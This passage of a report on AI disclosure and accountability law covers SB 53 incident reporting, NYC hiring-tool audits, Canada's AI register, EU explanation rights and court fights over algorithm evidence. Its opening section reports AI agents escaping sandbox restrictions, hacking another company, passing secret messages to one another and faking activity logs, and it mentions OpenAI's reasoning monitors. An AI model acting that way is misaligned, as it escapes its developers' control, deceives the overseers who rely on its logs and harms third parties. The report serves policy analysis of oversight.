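Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena found each part of that definition arguable. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but in July outsiders did not know whether they had tried to hide it. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking but did not plan a real attack on another company, so the exclusion probably does not apply. The increase in catastrophic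 risk is the hardest part to satisfy, because one costly break-in that injured nobody is far less serious than an event with 50 casualties.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". That was a defensible reading of the law, but he gave it before some of the most relevant evidence was public. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deception against a developer than escaping does. Arnold and Llerena had already pointed out the circularity of needing facts that a report is supposed to provide in order to decide whether the report is due.

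A compulsory report might not have added much, since the law would have required only a date and a plain statement. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave unanswered, including how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

METR and Redwood answered some of these questions because OpenAI chose to give them access. But Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. So although their report is good evidence of what the agents did, it is poor evidence of whether the company was careful.

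Voluntary disclosure was incomplete in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each announced further incidents after the Hugging Face attack became public. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Victims and reporters can expose a break-in at another company, but they have little chance of finding out that a model escaped its sandbox if it harmed nobody outside.

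### What officials did next

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general, not including California's, sent OpenAI a letter dated 3 August and made it public the next day. They told the company to preserve 11 categories of records, protect whistleblowers and stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could control them. They also alleged that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, including notes in which an agent explained how to escape the company's constraints. These allegations rest largely on press reports.

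A letter from 15 states to OpenAI is meant to preserve evidence in case they sue, and it warns that a court could punish the company for destroying records. The states relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy law. The letter does not ask OpenAI to publish or hand over anything, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes it as a demand for transparency. Evidence production would begin only if the 15 states went on to demand the records. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has also announced an investigation of the hack.

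The European Commission may be in a stronger position. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased model fairly well. It is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that OpenAI named, if that model was already on sale in Europe. Reading the exemption broadly would also leave a large gap in the Act's coverage, because companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

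On 21 August, OpenAI called for California's SB 53 to cover models in training and evaluation, becoming the first major AI company to seek changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Its proposal is narrow. Developers would monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not another incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

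Arnold and Llerena would go further and make loss of control or theft of a model reportable even when nobody is harmed. They would also require regular reports on unreleased models and give an agency power to update the rules and to investigate. That is a better design, since reporting a near miss takes a company little effort and an agency can ask for detail when the first account is alarming. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration has moved in the same direction. A report it published in November recommended baseline safety standards and a way to shut models down, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

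The breach also tested OpenAI's framework. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI later announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had paused some internal work on it. OpenAI also introduced monitors that read Astra's written reasoning during training and evaluation and can interrupt risky actions. The framework therefore influenced the company's actions, but OpenAI decided for itself when a model had reached the threshold, and several outsiders thought this had happened earlier.

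### Who may speak up

If companies decide what to report, employees may be the only people able to correct them. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose certain dangers, and from forbidding such disclosures. The term includes only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes contractors and most engineers.

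To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or the Office of Emergency Services.

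Other employees still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. That protection is less useful when a company does something dangerous but legal. An engineer outside the safety team who found the agents' hidden messages would have had to argue that the messages revealed a violation, and the state later decided that the incident was not even reportable.

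California's AI law gives real protection to the few employees who qualify as whistleblowers, so *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) is too strong in their case. Once such an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and a judge can block the retaliation while the case continues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month and inform directors every quarter. Employees who trust the company could use that channel to raise a concern early, but those who don't must decide, probably without a lawyer, whether the danger is serious enough to meet a statutory definition.

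### How much companies publish

The best-known measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do and what happens after release. A company earns a point when it discloses enough about an indicator, such as the sources of its training data.

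The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, and xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models after release. The average fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the range of scores is more informative than the fall. IBM's result suggests that a company can publish most of this information if it wants to, although IBM sells to businesses and has less to lose than a frontier developer from revealing how it trains its models.

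The index appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline for measuring the law's effects. It gives credit for disclosures whether or not anyone has checked them, so a company could score well with a detailed account of inadequate tests.

Since 1 January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022 and has no revenue threshold. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" that covers, among other things, where the data came from, whether they include personal information or copyrighted works, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Developers can give the size of a dataset as a general range. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own.

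A developer can probably comply by stating that it used public websites, licensed material and data from users. An author would learn from this that the developer may have copied books, but she would still need to sue to find out whether hers was one of them. A law that required a searchable list of sources would help her far more, but companies that treat their choice of data as a trade secret would object to it more strongly.

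### How far a state can compel speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that force people or companies to speak. Courts usually allow a state to require companies to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about a product, such as its ingredients. They review laws that make a company express an opinion much more strictly.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* shows that the First Amendment can block a disclosure requirement. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued. In September 2024 a federal appeals court held that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies take positions on contested political questions. California settled in February 2025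 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, made a similar argument against AB 2013 when it sued in December 2025. It also claimed that the law was too vague and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The decision did not settle the constitutional questions, but it left developers obliged to publish. The state has a stronger case here than it had against X Corp., since the source of a dataset is a fact in a way that the definition of extremism is not.

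SB 53 lies somewhere between the two, because it requires companies to disclose both facts, such as a model's release date, and judgements on which experts disagree, such as whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law is easier to defend because each company chooses its own thresholds and methods, so the state does not dictate a view. That may be a legal advantage of letting companies write their own frameworks, whatever the drawbacks for safety. A legislature that prescribed which dangers companies must discuss, and in what terms, would get reports that are easier to compare but would be more likely to lose in court. A rule requiring a secure sandbox for hacking tests would mostly avoid this problem, because it would regulate a company's conduct rather than its speech.

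## Notices and registers for hiring tools and government systems

SB 53 and its counterparts apply to companies that build AI, while other disclosure laws apply to deployers, such as employers and public agencies that use AI to rank, score or flag individuals. These laws may require a deployer to publish test results, list its systems in a public register or explain a decision to the person it affected. New York City, Canada and the European Union have each tried one of these requirements.

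### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to automated employment decision tools, which help employers choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, if a candidate asks in writing, the employer must disclose within 30 days the type of data the tool uses, the source of the data and its policy on keeping them. Employers can publish these details instead.

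The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.8, which just satisfies the 80% rule.

Many tools score each applicant and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 54 of 100 men and 46 of 100 women did. The ratio is 46 divided by 54, or 0.85, which looks reassuring. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6 divided by 14, or 0.43, and the employer can still publish the 0.85.

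The employer could also publish the 0.43 ratio and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. But federal discrimination law still applies, and a claimant could use a low published ratio as evidence. An employer with a bad result therefore has a reason not to publish it. The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

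### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does at least one of three things:

1. relies solely on the tool's output;
2. gives that output more weight than any other criterion; or
3. uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's own judgement.

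All three tests depend on how the employer uses the software. Two hospitals could buy the same ranking product, and only one would need an audit, because the other says its recruiters give the ranking and the interview equal weight. Each hospital decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. The vendor knows far more about the software than either hospital but has no duties under this law.

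Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to measure how many employers complied. In late 2023, 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about any audits or notices the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

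The other 373 employers, for which the students found no audit, had not necessarily broken the law. Some probably used no automated hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, posted the report somewhere obscure or withheld a damaging result. The students also could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that should and don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for jobs in New York City.

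### What the published audits are worth

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. Much of the difference arises because the first study counted ratios and the second counted audits, and a single audit report can contain dozens of ratios. Neither figure shows how biased hiring tools are in general, because employers with bad results may not have published them.

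Missing data make even the published ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and the auditor left them out of the calculation. The tool in the earlier example advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. Suppose it had also assessed 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women it rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 20 were women it advanced, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the worst case is unlikely, and when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

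An audit may also contain little or no data about the employer that posts it. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the hospital in the earlier example could post ratios based mostly on applicants to banks and airlines. If there are too few real records, auditors may use test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats people.

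### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and it has received few. This is unsurprising, since an applicant who never got a notice may not know that a tool was used.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at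 least 17 potential problems. All 32 had published audits, so this comparison leaves out employers that published nothing.

The department had warned that it was poorly equipped for this work. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), its head told the city council that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She described its policy as an "education-first approach". Sources disagree about the department's powers. Wright and colleagues write that the law does not let it investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempts it.

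The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the problems the Comptroller had identified. Better handling of complaints will not do much about employers that wrongly treat themselves as exempt, because their applicants have little reason to complain.

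The department's leadership has since changed. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reported in April that the new commissioner was Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By November the department had more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. It is not yet clear how much of that effort will go to hiring software. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

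### Canada's register of government AI

Canada's federal government published its first AI Register in November 2025, listing 409 systems at 42 departments and agencies. Each entry includes details such as the system's purpose, users, data sources, developer and stage of development. The government presented the register partly as a way for departments to avoid duplicating each other's work, so it was not designed only for people who want to challenge a decision.

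*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry. It found that 86% of the systems were for government employees and 21% used personal information, while about 24% of entries did not specify their data. The researchers also examined what the descriptions revealed about the algorithm, the office procedures around it and the judgement left to staff. One researcher assigned the initial codes and all four discussed them, but they did not measure agreement between independent coders. Their conclusions about tone and emphasis therefore depend on interpretation, although anyone can check whether an entry omits a particular fact.

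The omissions are clearest in the entry for Fuzzy Search, which the Canada Border Services Agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The system draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other in the register, and produces ranked matches and security flags. The entry gives almost no information about how officers review these flags, which would matter more to a traveller than the number of data banks. An officer might be free to ignore a flag, or might be required to carry out a search.

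Entries also vary in how they treat error. Some describe a system as a pilot whose results staff are still comparing with ordinary work. Others emphasise accuracy and speed for tasks where mistakes are likely, such as checking identity documents, and many do not mention errors or limits. The entries rarely explain how staff learn to recognise a wrong answer. They often assign the final decision to a person, but Das and colleagues argue that this can hide how far the software has narrowed that person's choices. For example, an officer who sees only the travellers that software has flagged is still formally responsible for each decision, but did not choose whom to examine.

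Training or safeguards may exist even where a register entry doesn't mention them, since the researchers studied only the register and not the offices. Some of this detail should appear in the Algorithmic Impact Assessments that Canadian federal agencies must complete when they automate decisions, and whose results they must publish. Das and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 government tools had a publicly available assessment. Linking each register entry to its assessment would be a simple improvement and would make missing assessments obvious.

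Registers can also miss whole systems. Canada's immigration department processes applications for visas and for study and work permits with Chinook, a widely criticized software tool. Canada's register has no entry under that name. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the government had left it out or listed it under another name, but either way, people who know it as Chinook cannot find it. New York City's annual list of government algorithms has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes auditors' concern that the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools.

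### The right to an explanation in Europe

Audits and registers describe systems, while European data protection law gives people some right to learn about their own cases. The leading decision is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court calls CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had concluded from an automated assessment that she could not be relied on to pay.

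Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain, but the agency replied that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the agency. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good. The Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, so CK sued again, and the second court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to reveal.

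An expert appointed in Vienna had proposed demanding disclosures. CK would receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. She would also get a list of scores the same method had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. A company cannot avoid the duty by pleading that its system is complicated. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. For instance, an agency might explain that she would have passed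 if she had lived at her address for two more years.

That would be more useful to most people than a formula, but harder to check. The Vienna court had worried that companies could give false explanations. The Court of Justice responded that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be balanced case by case and the person should not be left with no information.

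This is better than letting the company judge its own claim to secrecy, but it is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the decision that settled what that ruling meant. Even an accurate explanation would not show CK whether the system treats women worse than men. For that she would need figures for many people, like those in New York's audits.

The European right applies chiefly to decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that an earlier judgment extended this category to a credit score on which another company "draws strongly". The right would cover applicants whom a hospital rejected by software alone, but it might not cover them if recruiters really made the decision. As in New York, coverage depends on how much weight people give the software's output,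 but a European authority can demand the company's records and decide for itself.

### What a reader can do with a notice

In New York, the notice telling job applicants that software will assess them must include instructions for requesting another selection process. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability. Most applicants can therefore refuse the tool only by not applying for the job. They also cannot tell whether a human recruiter would treat them more fairly, because no law requires employers to publish figures on how fairly human recruiters treat applicants.

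An appeal helps someone more than a notice does once a decision has gone against her. When European law permits a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, she can contest the result, give her own view and ask for a human to intervene. The Court of Justice treated an explanation as a means of contesting the decision, since that is hard to do without knowing the reasons. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that earlier versions of Connecticut's SB 5 would have made employers using hiring tools give the core reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators dropped this requirement. From October 2027 employers will instead have to disclose such things as the tool's purpose, its trade name and the personal data it analyses.

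The trade name could still help an applicant who wants to sue, because she can use it to identify the software's maker. She would have to sue under discrimination law, because New York's law gives job seekers no right to sue over a missing audit or notice and leaves them dependent on the city to act. Illinois has gone further by making it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to fail to notify employees that it is using AI for covered purposes. Those duties began in January 2026, but by June the state had postponed the rules on what a notice must contain and when employers must give it.

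Canada's register offers the least to individuals. A traveller who reads the entry for Fuzzy Search learns that the border agency uses it, but not whether it flagged her, what the officer did with the flag or how to correct a false match. A journalist or member of parliament could use the same entry to start asking those questions.

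## Producing evidence about AI systems in court

A job applicant who wants more than a notice or a register entry usually has to sue. In the United States, a lawsuit lets her lawyers demand a company's internal records and question its staff under oath, which no disclosure law lets the public do. Companies often refuse these demands, and the judge's ruling on the refusal can decide a case long before trial.

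### From complaint to expert testimony

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the claimant alleges facts that, if true, would mean the defendant broke the law. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. To avoid dismissal, the claimant must make the claim plausible without having seen any of the defendant's records. Derek Mobley, who sued Workday, had little evidence except his rejections from more than a hundred jobs, one of which arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024, as Cen and colleagues recount, the judge found that the speed and pattern of the rejections made automated discrimination plausible and allowed his main claims to proceed. An applicant rejected three days after applying, during office hours, would have had less evidence that the decision was automated.

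In discovery, the next stage, each side can request documents and data, send written questions and take depositions, which are sworn interviews before trial. Under federal rules, the material requested must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the burden of producing it must be proportionate to the needs of the case. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a discrimination case from 2003, the claimant wanted emails stored on the bank's backup tapes, which were very expensive to restore. The court used a sample to estimate how much useful material the tapes held, then allowed the restoration and made the claimant pay part of the cost.

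A trade secret is valuable information that a company takes care to keep from its competitors. US civil courts can require a company to disclose trade secrets in discovery, but a judge can issue a protective order to limit their exposure. The order might allow only the other side's lawyers and experts to see the material and forbid them to use it outside the case. A company's confidential communications with its lawyers have stronger protection, known as privilege.

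Records about software are rarely clear without expert explanation, so claimants need experts, and the judge decides whether a jury may hear them. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Claimants can also lose an expert on procedural grounds. In a suit over Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, the claimants found a specialist in algorithmic accountability but presented him as a rebuttal witness. The judge barred him because his evidence belonged in their main case. The defendants had offered mostly fact witnesses, which left him few opinions to rebut.

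### What Workday's opponents asked for

The table shows the main disputes over discovery in the Workday case, as Cen and colleagues described them in spring 2026.

| Request | Workday's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data from tests for bias | The screening tool is "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data exist | The judge accepted this |
| Internal audits and the data behind them | Lawyers directed the audits, so the law protects them | The judge asked for further argument |
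| Records of who applied, their scores and the outcomes | The records belong to the employers | The employers referred the applicants back to Workday |
| Training data | Workday agreed to provide the data for one component | The applicants were still waiting |

Workday's first answer is hard to believe, because its own fact sheet says that it "performed statistical testing to detect impermissible bias" in the tool. By accepting the answer without further inquiry, the court also gave suppliers a reason not to test for bias, since a supplier that never tests has no results to hand over.

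The scores and outcomes, which are on Workday's servers, matter most. The applicants need them to calculate whether the software rejected older people more often. They also bear directly on Workday's argument in November that no evidence shows its AI scored the people in the age claim. The training data are a poor substitute because they don't show whom the software rejected.

Workday also suggested that the applicants buy job-seeker data from other companies and run their own analysis. Such data could not show how Workday's tool had treated anyone. Even records that did would be hard to analyse, because employers configure the tool differently and Mobley had applied to more than a hundred of them.

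### Needing evidence to ask for evidence

According to Cen and colleagues, companies object to requests like these in two ways. They may dispute the claimant's need for the evidence, arguing that a general description of the system is enough, that their own studies already prove the system reliable, or that the software played only a minor part in the decision. They may also argue that producing the evidence would harm or burden them or third parties, by revealing trade secrets, compromising users' privacy, or requiring an expensive or difficult search.

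The two kinds reinforce each other and leave the claimant in the Catch-22 mentioned earlier. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof", because a private company holds the evidence and can also demand reasons that the claimant could give only with that evidence.

They acknowledge that companies have withheld records for as long as there have been lawsuits. AI makes the problem worse because a claimant may also lack the experts, computing power and software tools to use what she receives. Their evidence comes from 13 cases or groups of related cases, which they found through their own knowledge, a casebook, news reports and AI search tools. Disputes that were settled quietly are unlikely to appear in this collection, so it is better evidence of how companies refuse to produce evidence than of how often they do.

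### Source code in criminal trials

The clearest record of refusals comes from criminal courts. TrueAllele is a program that analyses samples containing several people's DNA. It estimates how much more likely the evidence would be if a suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. Defendants have often asked to inspect its source code, but its maker, Cybergenetics, has refused on the ground that the code is a trade secret.

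In 2015, a California appeal court overturned an order to disclose TrueAllele's code in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*. The court relied partly on published articles and patents describing the method. It also noted that a declaration supporting the defence's request showed a good understanding of how TrueAllele worked, which "undercut" the claim to need more. This reasoning leaves defendants in a bad position if courts also reject requests from those who know too little as fishing expeditions.

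A New Jersey appeal court reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Pickett* in 2021. Cen and colleagues report that Cybergenetics or law enforcement carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies before the court. Mark Perlin, the program's developer, wrote six of the seven peer-reviewed ones. Every study predated the version that the prosecution used against Pickett. Validation studies cannot show that the code does what the published method describes, even when they show that the program usually gets the right answer.

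The defence still needed a specific reason to suspect TrueAllele's code, and it found one in FST, another program that used the same general method. A federal court had ordered disclosure of FST's code in 2016, and an audit found that the program left out some locations on the DNA that carried little information. FST's documentation did not mention this choice, and researchers later showed that leaving out those locations could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The audit proved that studies and documentation could miss such a flaw, though not that TrueAllele had one. The defence could make this argument without having seen TrueAllele's code.

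This route works only if someone has already forced disclosure about a similar product and is free to discuss what they found. The judge in the FST case at first restricted the code to the defence, then lifted the restriction in 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. Protective orders make judges more willing to order disclosure, but under a strict one the next defendant has to start again.

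Restrictive terms can also make access useless. Cybergenetics had offered to let Pickett's experts inspect the code in the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes. They would have needed $3 million of insurance and faced an automatic $1 million liability for a breach. The court found these conditions so burdensome that a meaningful review would be impossible, and instead ordered the code to be produced under a protective order.

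Pickett's success was unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which defendants sought TrueAllele's code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. Most requests failed whichever test for scientific evidence the court used. In the only federal case, the court ordered disclosure. The refusals carry less weight than 21 independent judgments would, because courts cited one another. The *Pickett* court called the accumulated rulings a "house of cards" built on the developer's own evidence. All three successful requests were among the more recent, and each pointed to errors that reviewers had found in comparable software.

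### A warning in place of access

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a risk score calculated by a secret method in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge mentioned the scores among other factors, ruled out probation and imposed six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how the tool weighted its inputs and whom it compared him with.

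The court held that he had enough information because he could check the answers and criminal records used by the tool, dispute the scores and read the maker's public guide. But a defendant who confirms that every input is correct still can't tell whether the tool scores people like him too high. The court relied on a validation study from New York while acknowledging that nobody had completed one for Wisconsin.

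The court required a written warning in any report to a Wisconsin judge that includes a COMPAS score. The warning must state that the maker keeps its method secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, that no study has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that the tool needs regular adjustment as populations change. It tells judges that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. Judges may still use the scores, so the warning protects the courts' practice at least as well as it protects defendants.

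### Proposed Rule 707

Perlin testified in person about TrueAllele, so defence lawyers could at least cross-examine him. A party might instead offer a program's output through a technician who ran it but knows nothing about how it works. Rule 702 does not clearly cover that, because nobody is testifying as an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to cover such output. The new rule would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to any output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it.

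The committee published a first draft in August 2025. Many commenters thought that its term "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether an expert should always have to vouch for the output. A redraft in May 2026 covers only artificial intelligence. It requires notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert, with an exception for other convincing proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. Under the committee's explanatory note, judges would consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to the system. Defendants have made a similar argument about access to TrueAllele.

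The rule is a long way from taking effect. The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to send the redraft out for comment and planned to consult technical experts first. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium to consider whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

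Even if the rule is adopted, it will do little to help someone like Mobley. It applies when a party relies on an AI system to prove something, and it gives nobody a new right to inspect a system that the other side wants to keep out of court.

### When the company says a person decided

Companies can also argue that their software is irrelevant because an employee made the final decision. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the families of elderly patients allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off care after patients left hospital. UnitedHealth replied that the program was only a guide and that doctors made the decisions.

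The patients' insurance documents had promised decisions by doctors and clinical staff, so the families sued for breach of contract. That made the program's role in those decisions the central question in the case. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict forecast, and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. If this is true, a doctor's signature is weak evidence that the doctor made the decision.

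UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the program had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The families would have had to survive a ruling on that question before learning how often staff overrode the program across all patients. The magistrate judge refused in September 2025. Cen and colleagues report that the families won access to documents about the program's design, purpose and use, including whether UnitedHealth meant it to supplant doctors' judgement. The court denied them the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines. This division was reasonable for a contract claim, because an email about staffing targets may be better evidence of a broken promise than the code.

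The families will find it harder to prove how often the program was wrong. They cite an error rate of about 90%, but that figure comes from denials that patients appealed. Only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to do so.

State Farm raises the same defence in *Huskey v. State Farm*, a discrimination case. Two Black homeowners allege that the insurer's software subjected Black customers' claims to extra scrutiny. State Farm admits using almost two dozen automated tools but argues that individual employees handled each claim. If that is right, the homeowners may have to sue one by one, since US courts generally require a common practice before people can sue as a group. The first phase of discovery yielded about 14,700 pages and confirmed that the tools existed, but it produced no data on individual claims and did not establish whether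 anyone had tested the tools for racial bias. State Farm then asked the court to decide on that record whether a group could sue. In June 2025 the judge refused and ordered the next phase of discovery.

A Canadian court was more easily persuaded in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024). Applicants for a study permit and a visa wanted the spreadsheets that Chinook, the immigration department's processing tool, had shown to the officer who refused their applications. The court accepted the government's description of Chinook as a way of displaying information and found the spreadsheets unnecessary. The department had deleted them as part of its daily routine. The judge remarked that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" but did not order the department to stop.

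### Searching training data and chat logs

*The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI* shows what a claimant with money and good lawyers can get. The newspaper sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied its articles to train ChatGPT and that the chatbot could reproduce them. The case is part of combined proceedings that cover 16 copyright lawsuits (National Law Review, 2026).

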